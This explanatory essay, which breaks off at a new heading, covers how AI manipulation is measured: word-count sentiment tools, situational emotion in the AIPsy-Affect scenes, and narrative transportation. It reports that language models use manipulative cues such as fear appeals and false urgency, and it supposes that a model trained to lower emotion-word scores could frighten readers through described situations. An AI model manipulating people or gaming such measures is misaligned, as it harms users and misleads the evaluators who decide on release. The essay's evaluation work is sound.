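# Measuring manipulative persuasion by language models beyond emotional word choice

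## Emotion in the words and emotion in the situation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do. Language models can now write persuasive messages on request, and they also produce persuasive text when nobody has asked for it, for instance while giving advice. Some of this persuasion is helpful. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that people sign up for fitness or study coaching because they want someone to push them.

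The concern is manipulation in particular, and measuring it requires a way to recognise it in a text. Emotional language is a convenient sign to use because software can count words such as "terrifying" in millions of messages at almost no cost. But a text can also frighten readers by describing frightening events in plain words. A tool that counts emotional words will tend to miss such texts, and may flag others that frighten nobody.

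### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This definition covers both honest argument and trickery.

Rational persuasion, in their account, works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about their goal, the listener has room to reflect, and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A manipulator may misrepresent the facts or exploit mental shortcuts and biases, such as the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Neither coercion, which forcibly restricts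 a person's options, nor nudging, which changes how a choice is presented, counts as manipulation.

These definitions derive from the framework of El-Sayed and colleagues, who concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Because the conversation contains both kinds of influence, an evaluator would be wrong to apply either label to the whole of it.

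Emotion does not settle the matter either. El-Sayed and colleagues accept the view that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account. Nobody has manipulated a smoker who hears an accurate description of lung disease and feels afraid: the disease is frightening, and the fear is a fair response to it. So the presence of emotion in a message, however well an instrument detects it, leaves open whether the message manipulates. (Philosophers and legislators have proposed several tests for that, and they do not all agree.)

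Standard illustrations of manipulation vary emotional tone, quality of information and outcome all at once, which makes their separate roles easy to overlook. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which introduces the Akbulut study for Google DeepMind, contrasts two AI models. One gives a person facts that lead to a well-informed healthcare decision and better health. The other uses fear to pressure the person into an ill-informed decision that harms them. This contrast works well as an introduction, but a real message can be frightening, accurate and good for the reader, or calm, misleading and bad for them.

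### What the model does and what happens to the person

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself. They hold that manipulation always does this kind of harm, even when it fails or other considerations outweigh the wrong, because it is an attempt to subvert a person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only when the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against their own interest.

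A household might buy a burglar alarm because of a manipulative message and be better off, in which case there is process harm but no outcome harm. Honest persuasion can also lead to a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Each kind of harm has its own stand-in measure. For process harm it is propensity, which is how often a model's responses contain manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight of these, which they call cues:

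- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means casting some group as alien or bad
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Overall propensity is the share of responses that contain at least one cue. Each cue also has its own rate. Suppose a model writes 200 responses, of which 30 contain an appeal to fear and 10 contain false urgency, including 5 that contain both. The rates for the two cues are 15% and 5%. The overall propensity is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, because a response with both cues counts once.

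Persuasive effect, which is how much beliefs or actions change relative to a comparison condition, serves as the stand-in for outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues call this "persuasive efficacy" and report it as an odds ratio, using a comparison group that read a set of one-sided information cards and had no conversation with a model. For example, if 30 of 100 people who read a message buy an alarm, against 20 of 100 in the comparison group, the odds are 30/70 and 20/80, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the message made no difference.

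The researchers deliberately chose the word "persuasive" over "manipulative". A change of mind after a conversation may come from the manipulative parts, the honest parts or both, so a large persuasive effect does not prove manipulation. Propensity and persuasive effect also need to be measured separately, because the study found that propensity did not consistently predict persuasive effect.

Developers now make such measurements before they release a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks that the company assesses before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always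 assess. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to reporting on their risk assessment before they place a model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A faulty measure of manipulation can therefore distort a decision about whether to release a model.

### Lexical and situational affect

The sentence "I am furious" both expresses a person's anger and names it. From sentences like this, researchers who study the inner workings of language models could not tell whether a model had registered the anger or only the word. Keeman (2026) created *AIPsy-Affect* to separate the two. It includes 192 short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote to evoke one of eight emotions without naming it. A scene about rage could not contain "furious", "livid" or any close synonym, or phrases such as "lost his temper".

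In one of these scenes, a father sits at a table with his daughter's college fund statement, which shows a balance of zero. His brother's signature is on the withdrawal form, which covers six transactions over nine months. The latest was in the same week that the brother sat at this table and told him to put more money in for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. No word in the scene names a feeling, so the reader infers the anger from what the brother did and to whom.

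Each scene has a neutral twin. The twin of this one has the same father, brother, statement and phone, and is almost the same length (81 words against 82). But the fund has grown by four percent, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and the father adds the figures to a spreadsheet. The two texts are a matched pair, meaning they differ only in the feature under test. Here that feature is the situation, which is a betrayal in one text and routine paperwork in the other.

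Lexical affect is the emotion carried by individual words such as "terrifying" or "heartbreaking". Situational affect is the emotion that comes from the events a text describes, regardless of wording. Most emotional writing has both, but either can occur without the other. A furniture ad for "terrifyingly low prices" uses a fear word without frightening readers, while the college fund scene evokes emotion without using emotional words.

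The line between emotion in the words and emotion in the situation is a little blurred. "Burglar" is the ordinary word for someone who breaks into houses, so it describes the situation, but it also has unpleasant connotations. Keeman treats such words as part of the situation and labels words emotional only if they name or directly express a feeling. That seems the most workable distinction.

### Four versions of one message

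Suppose a security company asks a language model for a short message recommending its paid home-alarm service. The model might write any of the four messages below. The burglary rate is invented, but we treat it as true in all of them.

- Version A, plain facts: "Local records include every break-in through a door or a window, on any day of the week and at any hour of the day. Last year burglars broke into 12 of every 1,000 homes in this area. We recommend our monitored alarm service, which costs $30 a month."
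- Version B, the same facts with emotional words: "Local records include every terrifying break-in through a door or a window, on any day of the week and at any hour of the day. Last year burglars broke into a horrifying, heartbreaking 12 of every 1,000 homes in this area. We recommend our monitored alarm service, which costs $30 a month."
- Version C, a scene in plain words: "A parent comes home at six with a toddler and finds the back door open, mud on the carpet and a light on upstairs. Last year burglars broke into 12 of every 1,000 homes in this area. We recommend our monitored alarm service, which costs $30 a month."
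- Version D, the same scene with emotional words: "A parent comes home at six with a toddler and finds the back door open, mud on the carpet and a terrifying light on upstairs. Last year burglars broke into a horrifying, heartbreaking 12 of every 1,000 homes in this area. We recommend our monitored alarm service, which costs $30 a month."

Versions A and C have 48 words each. B and D have 52, because each adds the same three emotional words and an article. The rate, the price and the recommendation are the same in all four versions, so A and B differ only in wording, as do C and D.

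The comparison between A and C is rougher. They differ only in the opening sentence, but that sentence adds people, objects and a story as well as a threat, and any of these could affect a reader. A closer control, following Keeman's method, would have the same parent and toddler come home at six to a locked door and a clean carpet. Vivid detail might still have some effect by itself, so Keeman's collection also contains 48 detailed passages with no human stakes, including one about a lathe machining brass.

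A and C contain no emotional words, and B and D contain three each. Counting these words correctly separates B from A, but it also gives C the same score as A, which very probably differs from how human readers would judge them. C describes a light on upstairs in a house that should be empty, with a small child at the door, which is alarming to picture. Many people would find C more unsettling than A, and some would find it more unsettling than B, which adds emotional adjectives to a dry statistic. How readers actually respond to texts like these is an empirical question, but A and C would get the same score whatever the answer. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), an analysis of speeches in the US Congress, notes that methods of this type usually take their scores from fixed word lists and often ignore the context in which a word appears.

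This three-word tally is simpler than one based on a real list. Some real lists may well include "burglars" and "alarm", but both words occur in all four versions, so counting them would not distinguish the versions.

The same error would distort measures of propensity. If the detector counted fear words, a model that mostly wrote messages like C would appear not to appeal to fear, and a model that wrote messages like B would look worse, perhaps wrongly. Training could add to the problem, because a developer who rewarded a model for lowering the count might get one that uses fewer adjectives but describes more frightening situations, such as an open back door. Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge rather than word counts. The judge is a language model prompted to label each response, and it can at least in principle take the whole situation into account.

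This does not by itself make C manipulative. Burglaries do look like that from the doorstep, and the next sentence gives the true rate. But 988 of every 1,000 homes had no break-in last year, and a reader picturing the open door may give that figure too little weight. A better emotion detector would not settle whether C is honestly vivid or an attempt to draw attention away from the statistic, because that depends on more than the amount of emotion in it.

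## How word-counting tools score a text and what they miss

The three-word tally that gave versions A and C the same score was cruder than the tools researchers use. Their word lists have thousands of entries, some lists rate the strength of each word, and at least one program also adjusts for grammar. These refinements fix several problems but not the main one, which is that someone assigned each word's emotional value before seeing the message.

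### How VADER computes a score

VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) is a free program, built for social media posts, that rates text from negative to positive. Hutto and Gilbert collected more than 9,000 words, slang terms, acronyms and emoticons, and paid ten people to rate each one on its own from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the items whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters broadly agreed, which left just over 7,500. An item's average rating is its valence, which is 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

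Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, show how one widely available version of the program scores a text:

1. It gives each listed word its valence. All other words count as zero.
2. It checks the three words before each listed word. An intensifier such as "very" pushes the valence 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" pulls it 0.293 closer. The adjustment is a little smaller if the modifier is two or three words away.
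3. A negation among the same three words multiplies the valence by −0.74, so "not good" gets 1.9 × −0.74, or about −1.4.
4. "But" halves every valence before it and multiplies every valence after it by 1.5.
5. The program adds up the valences to get a sum, S. Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves S another 0.292 away from zero.
6. It converts S into a compound score, S/√(S² + 15), which always lies between −1 and +1.

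One of Hutto and Gilbert's examples is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." The "but" halves the score for "great" from 3.1 to 1.55 and strengthens the score for "horrible" by half, from −2.5 to −3.75. The sum S is therefore −2.2, and the compound score is −2.2/√(4.84 + 15), or −0.49. This division compresses large sums, so an S of 2 gives 0.46, 4 gives 0.72 and 20 gives 0.98. Hutto and Gilbert count compound scores above 0.05 as positive, those below −0.05 as negative and the rest as neutral.

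VADER works well on the social media posts it was designed for. On about 4,000 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average rating of 20 people, compared with 0.888 for individual raters. But people who post about a meal or a film usually say outright whether they liked it. VADER's grammar rules handle statements of that kind, and none of them considers what is happening to the people in a text.

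### The NRC Emotion Lexicon and LIWC

VADER has a single scale, so fear, grief and anger all score as "negative". The NRC Emotion Lexicon instead links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative feeling in general. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* lists it as crowdsourced, meaning that many ordinary people supplied the judgements. A program counts the words in each of these categories, and researchers usually divide by the length of the text to get a share.

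LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. Its categories cover much more than emotion, including words for thinking, certainty and cause. The version that Hutto and Gilbert compared with VADER had almost 4,500 words in 76 categories, including 406 for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. They point out that it ignored intensity, so a sentence calling the food "exceptional" scored the same as one calling it "okay" because each had one positive word.

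VADER adds up word scores, so a long text can reach an extreme score through many mild words. Percentages don't accumulate with length, so pasting ten copies of a message together leaves them unchanged.

### Scoring the four alarm messages

Kelber's *Sentiment Analysis* prints part of VADER's word list, which gives "alarm" a valence of −1.4. The other values in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that "terrifying", "horrifying" and "heartbreaking" each have a valence of −2.5, the same as "horrible", and that every remaining word in the four messages has zero. Suppose also that an NRC-style list tags "burglars", "alarm", "terrifying" and "horrifying" as fear words, and that a LIWC-style list of negative-emotion words contains only the three emotional adjectives.

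| Version | VADER sum S | VADER compound | Fear words (NRC-style) | Negative-emotion words (LIWC-style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain facts | −1.4 | −0.34 | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| B, facts with emotional words | −8.9 | −0.92 | 4 of 52 (7.7%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| C, plain scene | −1.4 | −0.34 | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| D, scene with emotional words | −8.9 | −0.92 | 4 of 52 (7.7%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |

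The more elaborate tools give the same result as the simple count. Assigning different values to words that all four messages share, such as "broke" or "recommend", would change every score but leave A and C equal. Their scores could differ only if a word in one of the opening sentences had a value. If "mud" were on the list, C would score differently from A, but only because of how ten raters had rated that word.

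Version A also counts as clearly negative, at −0.34, only because the product is an alarm. "Alert" has a valence of +1.2, so the same message would score +0.30 if the company sold an "alert service" instead. Numbers can also change the score, because VADER's list includes chat codes such as "143", which stands for "I love you" and has a valence of +3.2, and "187", American slang for murder, at −3.1. If version A gave the burglary rate as 143 of every 10,000 homes, it would score +0.42. At 187 of every 10,000, it would score −0.76, although the risk would be less than half a percentage point higher.

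Such accidents matter a good deal for a single short message, but less in a large collection of texts, where many of them cancel out. One of Kelber's sample product reviews calls an item garbage and "a dumpster fire" and complains that it fell apart. VADER gave the review +0.44, the same score as the word "good" by itself. The positive words presumably came from the reviewer's advice to "do yourself a favor and save the money."

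Better lists could fix some of these errors, but not the tie between A and C, which comes from scoring words one at a time. "The burglar left before the toddler came home" and "The toddler came home before the burglar left" contain the same eight words, but the child walks in on an intruder only in the second. Any method that adds or averages fixed values for single words must give both sentences the same score, however long its list or careful its ratings. VADER's rules take some account of word order, but they make no difference here because neither sentence contains a negation, an intensifier or "but".

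### A test on scenes without emotion words

Keeman's AIPsy-Affect collection, the source of the college fund scene, provides the most direct evidence of how these tools perform on situational affect. Keeman ran automatic tools on it to confirm that the emotion words were gone, which also tested the tools.

The 192 emotional scenes, each paired with a neutral control, cover eight target emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance, with four scenes for each combination. Because every emotion appears in every kind of situation, a tool that reacted only to talk of money could not be mistaken for one that recognised anger.

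Besides the vivid passages without human stakes, the collection has 48 moderately intense scenes, which have lower or more distant stakes and cover three of the six situations. For comparison, Keeman took 90 texts full of emotion words from an older public collection.

VADER did separate the emotional scenes from the neutral ones. Keeman's test statistic compares every emotional scene with every neutral one, for a total of 36,864 pairs. The emotional scene scored higher in about 31% of pairs and lower, meaning more negative, in the other 69%. If the scores were unrelated to whether a scene was emotional, each figure would be about 50%.

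VADER also scored the vivid passages without emotion lower than the neutral controls in about 68% of pairings. It therefore distinguished passages about lathes and textile manufacturing from the controls almost as well as it distinguished scenes of betrayal and loss. Keeman attributes this to technical words such as "error" and "block". The moderate scenes, which do contain emotion, scored lower than the controls in only about 58% of pairings, and that difference was not statistically significant.

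Keeman attributes VADER's scores on the emotional scenes to the vocabulary of the situations. None of the 441 strongly rated words that appeared in the texts named an emotion, but a scene about medical failure may well contain "death" or "died". This explanation seems right, though limited, and it qualifies the claim that word counts miss situational affect, since a list that includes "died" will catch some frightening events. It will miss Version C, which describes ordinary things, an open door and a light upstairs, in ordinary words.

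The list of matches also shows how much noise the scores contain. "Death" and "died" occurred eight times each, but the most common match by far was "hand", with 40 occurrences. VADER rates "hand" at +2.2, higher than "good", probably because "HAND" is chat shorthand for "have a nice day". sentibank's *VADER*, a guide to the word list, explains that the program compares words in lower case, so the greeting and the body part get the same rating. The counts combine all the texts without emotion words, so they do not show which words made the emotional and neutral scenes score differently.

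Keeman adds that VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. Scenes of amazement had a median of −0.45 and scenes of admiration −0.19, while rage scored +0.04, grief +0.06 and loathing +0.07. The errors on the two positive emotions are more convincing, because the scores for the three negative ones are close to zero. By Hutto and Gilbert's cutoff, rage counts as neutral, and grief and loathing are barely positive. The sixth emotion, vigilance, scored −0.23, but it is debatable whether watchfulness should score as positive at all. These scores are better described as having no useful relation to the target emotion than as having the wrong sign.

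The NRC lexicon did worse. It counted a higher share of emotion words in the neutral controls (7.1%) than in the emotional scenes (6.0%). Negative words were slightly more common in the emotional scenes, at 1.3% against 0.9%. The lexicon also could not tell the eight emotions apart. Six of its eight categories showed no significant difference between the emotions, and the differences in the other two, anger and trust, were weak enough that running eight tests could have produced them by chance.

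### A classifier that reads context

Keeman's third tool was DistilRoBERTa, a small neural network trained on Reddit comments to assign text to one of seven classes. Unlike a word list, it processes each word together with the words around it. It gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, against 0.287 for the moderate scenes and 0.236 for the neutral controls. This is the correct order, which the word lists did not produce, but the separation was modest. An emotional scene outscored a neutral one in about 73% of pairings, slightly above VADER's 69%.

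The classifier's first choice of emotion was correct for 10 of the 192 emotional scenes (5.2%), compared with 82.5% of the texts with emotion words. Keeman notes that random guessing among seven classes would be correct 14.3% of the time, and concludes that the classifier can tell whether emotion is present but not which emotion it is.

The classifier probably scored below chance partly because it often chose "neutral", which is always wrong for the emotional scenes. It has a probability for "emotional", which implies that one of its seven classes is "neutral". If so, "neutral" had an average probability of about 0.56 on these scenes and must often have been the first choice. The low score would then reflect a lean towards "no emotion" at least as much as confusion between emotions. Keeman also finds real confusion, with probability concentrated on disgust for most of the target emotions.

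The classifier's seven classes also do not match the eight target emotions. If one class is neutral, at least two emotions have no class of their own. This mismatch cannot explain the whole gap, because the classifier did well on comparison texts covering the same eight emotions. DistilRoBERTa is also small by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about how a large language model would handle the same scenes.

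### How much weight the results can bear

Keeman wrote every scene alone. The other checks were automatic, and no group of readers rated how the scenes made them feel. The label "rage" on the college fund scene is therefore one clinical psychologist's judgement. The label is sensible, but a reader might feel grief for the brothers' lost friendship or disgust at the theft. A tool that returns "sadness" may then match the reader's feeling but not the label. Keeman acknowledges the single author and plans a replication with several clinicians. Ratings from ordinary readers would be at least as valuable, because readers' feelings are what matter for persuasion.

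The NRC result is also partly circular. While writing the scenes, Keeman checked them against a list assembled partly from the NRC lexicon, used VADER as a second check, and rewrote whatever they flagged, so it is unsurprising that the NRC lexicon then found few emotion words. The editing suited its purpose, which was to build texts that word lists could not sort. The scenes therefore show that word lists can fail on strongly emotional text, but they give no estimate of how often this happens with text that nobody edited to defeat the lists, where most frightening messages probably contain at least a few frightening words.

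Finally, the scenes are short third-person narratives in English that do not try to persuade anyone. Version C has a product, a price and a statistic after its opening scene, and a tool might do better or worse on a message of that kind. The percentages might therefore not carry over to persuasive messages, but the tools would still be unable to tell apart two texts with the same words, because of how the scores work.

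### Why concreteness ratings do not solve the problem

Since version C works through a picture, researchers might count picturable words instead of emotional ones. Psychologists have also asked people to rate how far a word refers to something a person can see, touch or otherwise perceive. The average rating is the word's concreteness, which is high for "carpet" but not for "risk". Averaging these ratings over a text gives a rough measure of how easy it is to picture.

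Such a measure might well separate version C from a message made up of abstract claims about security. It would be worse at separating C from version A, which already has a door, a window, burglars and homes. It also doesn't measure threat. The closer control for C, with its locked door and clean carpet, is about as concrete as C itself, and a passage about a lathe machining brass is more concrete than most frightening texts. A tool that used concreteness as a warning sign for fear appeals would flag recipes and assembly instructions.

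Rating more properties of each word does not solve this problem. The NRC group also publishes a lexicon of valence, arousal (how excited or calm a word is) and dominance (how powerful or weak). According to Mohammad, the 2025 version covers about 55,000 terms, including many phrases. A researcher could add concreteness and have four scores for every word in version C. Those scores would still miss the danger, because it depends on whether the burglar or the toddler is already in the house when the other arrives, and no single word conveys that.

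### What word counts are still good for

Word counts remain an easy way to measure emotional wording, and anyone can check which words produced a score. Emotional wording also carries some information about persuasion. In *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, Rocklage and colleagues combined laboratory experiments with real-world data and found that people who intend to persuade shift towards more emotional words without being told to. In one experiment, they did so even where emotional appeals might backfire. The researchers also found direct evidence that people link persuasion and emotion in memory.

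A rise in emotional wording can therefore be a clue that a human writer is trying to persuade, but it does not show that the wording works, let alone that it manipulates. A language model may have picked up the habit of using more emotional words to persuade from human text, but a developer can also train it to write more calmly or instruct it to avoid emotional language.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, used LIWC to see how instructions change a model's wording. They had twelve models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argue about controversial topics such as the death penalty, abortion and climate change. One prompt asked for emotional arguments, another for rational arguments, and a baseline prompt asked only for arguments that would change someone's mind. The researchers treated LIWC's emotion categories as signs of emotional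 persuasion and its thinking categories, such as insight, causation and certainty, as signs of rational persuasion.

The emotional prompts raised the share of emotional words. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, words from LIWC's broad affect category reached about 11%, while words for anxiety made up less than half a percent. The counts therefore reflect a deliberate change of style, and a developer could use them to notice that a new model writes more emotionally than the last one.

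The other results are harder to interpret. Emotional prompts also raised scores in nearly all the categories meant to indicate rational persuasion, and words for anger were more common under rational prompts than under emotional ones. The researchers call the first result a paradox and suggest that emotional and rational persuasion work together. That is possible, but the categories may not measure what their names suggest. A plea to "think about" a grieving family probably counts towards the thinking words, although it offers no reasons. A sober argument about the death penalty may need words for violence and hostility just to state its subject.

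Another weakness of the baseline comparison is that only the emotional and rational prompts described the listener's gender and personality, so any difference from the baseline could come from those details. The emotional and rational prompts differ only in the kind of argument they request, so differences between their texts are much easier to attribute to that request. The study did not measure whether any of the texts persuaded a reader.

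The researchers used human judges to identify strategies that word categories do not cover. Four judges labelled 517 responses for six classic principles of influence, and at least three had to agree. They found appeals to what other people do or think in 59% of the responses and appeals to authority in about 46%. An appeal to what other people do can contain no emotional words, as in "Most of your neighbours have already signed up."

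Because word counts don't measure the situation a text describes, they are useful for comparing the emotional wording of two versions separately from their content. A researcher who wants to know whether the scene in version C affects readers must first check that C doesn't have more emotional wording than its control. Equal counts are good evidence that it doesn't, provided that someone also checks that the matched words don't include any like "hand" or "143".

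## Narrative transportation: how absorption in a story changes beliefs

If version C persuades more readers than a control with equally calm wording, the difference must come from the scene. Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation, and they theorize that an absorbed reader stops arguing with the story, which could explain the scene's effect. Most of their tests used short stories, films and broadcasts by human authors, not text from language models.

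### How absorption could change a belief

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with part of what is there, and comes back a little changed. Green and Brock (2000) built a testable theory on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They define transportation as a state in which a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings are all focused on the events of the story.

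Green and Brock expected this state to reduce counterarguing, or mentally raising objections while reading. An absorbed reader is reluctant to check claims and may overlook known facts that contradict them. Imagined events may also feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers also grow attached to characters, whose views and experiences then influence them more. A reader of version C might picture the light upstairs without asking how many homes had no break-in, feel as if they had stood at that door themselves, and share the parent's fear for the toddler.

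Most persuasion research at the time dealt with arguments rather than stories. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, one of the main theories, people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge it on its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as the presence of an expert. Green and Brock describe careful judgement as divergent, because the reader's thoughts go out to other knowledge and opinions. A careful reader of version A might compare $30 a month with the value of what a burglar could take, or ask who compiled the records. They describe transportation as convergent, because the reader's thoughts stay on the story. An absorbed reader of version C would mostly want to know who is upstairs.

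Among about 270 students, Green and Brock found a correlation of only 0.09, which was not statistically significant, between how much people enjoy thinking hard and how absorbed they reported being in a story. The correlation should be higher if absorption were just another form of careful thought.

Later work suggests that absorbed readers don't leave the real world behind entirely. Green and Appel (2024) report in *Narrative Transportation* that viewers' attention rises and falls during a film and is strongest at suspenseful moments. One group of researchers found that more transported people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories often bring back memories that fit them, and these memories reinforce the message, but an experience that contradicts the story can make a reader critical. Someone whose home was burgled may therefore know more about the events in version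 C than other readers and still raise fewer objections.

Version C may be too short to absorb readers much. According to Green and Brock, a story has a beginning, a middle and an end, and involves an unanswered question, unresolved conflict or unfinished activity. Version C leaves a question open, but it has only one sentence of story before the statistic and the sales pitch. Green and Brock also expected openly persuasive texts to produce less transportation, partly because few readers suspend disbelief for an advertiser. Researchers have since studied brief testimonials and story-based advertisements, which are closer to version C, but Green and Brock's experiments used stories of three and nine pages.

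### Measuring absorption and objections

Green and Brock's Transportation Scale has 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much") after finishing a story. Eleven are general, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally" and "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." Three of these are scored in reverse, including "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative." The other four measure how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or settings. Total scores range from 15 to 105.

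The statements form three clusters, for thinking, feeling and imagery, and correlations between the clusters ranged from only 0.21 to 0.41. A reader can therefore feel a lot while picturing little, or the reverse. The full scale also predicted beliefs more consistently than any single cluster did, which is a reason not to measure absorption by emotional intensity alone. Appel and colleagues published a quicker, six-item version in 2015. Some researchers have instead tried heart rate, skin conductance and brain imaging, but Green and Appel warn that these signals are hard to interpret because the same brain region takes part in many processes.

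Researchers traditionally measure counterarguing by thought-listing. People write down every thought they had while reading, and coders sort the thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. This works well for arguments. For example, a student who reads an essay in favour of compulsory final exams might write "Senior exams are a bad idea," which is plainly unfavourable.

Thought-listing did not work for Green and Brock's first story, about the murder of a child. Readers wrote thoughts such as "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life," which neither support nor oppose any claim. Green and Brock therefore invented "Pinocchio circling", in which readers go back through the text and circle anything that seems false. Thought-listing should suit the alarm messages better, because all four make an explicit recommendation. "Thirty dollars is too much" and "12 in 1,000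 isn't many" would both count as objections.

### Green and Brock's four experiments

In the first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story from a bestselling book about the physiology of dying. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The story never argues that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need supervision, but Green and Brock measured whether readers drew such conclusions anyway. The fourth experiment used "Two Were Left", a story with an implied lesson about loyalty, in which a starving boy and his dog drift on the ice without harming each other until a pilot rescues them.

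| Experiment | Students | What the researchers varied | Effect on transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Label (fact or fiction) | None |
| 2 | 69 | Label; three sets of reading instructions | None that was reliable |
| 3 | 274 | Label (fact, fiction or dream); two sets of instructions | None |
| 4 | 258 | Label; two sets of instructions | Instructions changed it, the label did not |

In their first three experiments, Green and Brock split readers into more and less transported halves and compared them on four sets of beliefs: how common stabbings are, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, whether the world is just, and whether crime pays. In all 12 comparisons, the more transported readers gave answers closer to the story. By my calculation from the published means, the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations in 11 comparisons and 0.8 in the other. Many of the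 gaps were unreliable individually, but the pooled results for each set of beliefs were significant. In the second experiment, the more transported readers also circled fewer false notes, an average of 4.1 compared with 10.5.

These results do not show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already saw the world as violent might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict transportation. But noticing false notes could still have made readers less absorbed, rather than absorption making them notice fewer.

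To establish cause, the researchers had to manipulate transportation themselves. In the second experiment, they told some students to imagine being Katie's sister and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. Average transportation was 73.9 for the first group, 65.0 for the second and 70.7 for students who simply paid attention. The averages fell in the expected order, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Several students in the second group said they had tried to follow the instructions but got caught up in the story. The researchers dropped the word task in the third experiment, where imagining oneself as the sibling made no difference.

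Only the fourth experiment successfully manipulated transportation. Its story was less gripping, and students had to confirm that they understood the instructions. Students who hunted for words as they read scored 59.0 on the transportation scale, against 63.8 for ordinary readers. On a seven-point measure of story-consistent beliefs, ordinary readers averaged 4.86 and word-hunters 4.65, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so the word hunt removed more than half of the story's apparent effect.

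This is the best causal evidence in the paper, but looking for hard words interferes with understanding a story as well as with getting absorbed in it. Participants who looked for hard words made slightly more mistakes on a test of the plot and mentioned fewer story elements when they listed their thoughts. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when Green and Brock adjusted for the test results (p = 0.10), although it remained significant when they adjusted for the listed thoughts (p = 0.04). Some of the effect may reflect how much of the story people took in.

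Labelling the story fact or fiction made little difference to transportation or beliefs in any of the experiments. In the first, about a third of the students could not correctly recall the label afterwards, so inattention might have explained the result. In the fourth, students had to acknowledge the label before they started. Only 11 of 165 then got it wrong, and the label still had no detectable effect. However, a small effect could go undetected in samples of this size, and in the second experiment students who remembered the label did respond more to the "true" story on two of the four sets of beliefs. If these results carry over to advertising, labelling the scene in version C a "dramatisation" might not weaken its effect much.

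### What the story provides and what the reader brings

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to identify the causes and effects of transportation. In their model, the storyteller supplies a plot, characters, a climax and an outcome, which the reader interprets in light of their own knowledge, attention and personality. The reader becomes transported by empathising with the characters and picturing the plot.

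According to a summary of the results in OnFiction (2014), an online magazine about the psychology of fiction, transportation was higher among people who knew the genre, paid more attention, were easily transported in general, had more education or were female. The gender difference does not hold for every story. Green and Brock found it in some groups that read the murder story but not in the group that read about the boy and his dog.

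An earlier analysis, *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012), found that transportation had an average correlation of 0.17 with characteristics of the reader and 0.10 with features of the story. The strongest correlations were with a reader's general tendency to become transported (0.27) and familiarity with the topic (0.22). The ranking of these factors is probably more reliable than the exact figures. The 2012 analysis put the correlation between transportation and attitudes at 0.11, whereas the 2014 article reported an average of 0.33 for beliefs, attitudes and intentions together.

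The alarm company's scene would therefore probably absorb a parent who has had a break-in more than a student in a hall of residence. A developer who tested the scene only on students could underestimate its effect on the people most likely to buy.

### Stories against silence and stories against statistics

Whether stories persuade is a separate question from whether transportation is the reason. The results of meta-analyses, which pool data from many experiments, differ depending on what the story is compared with.

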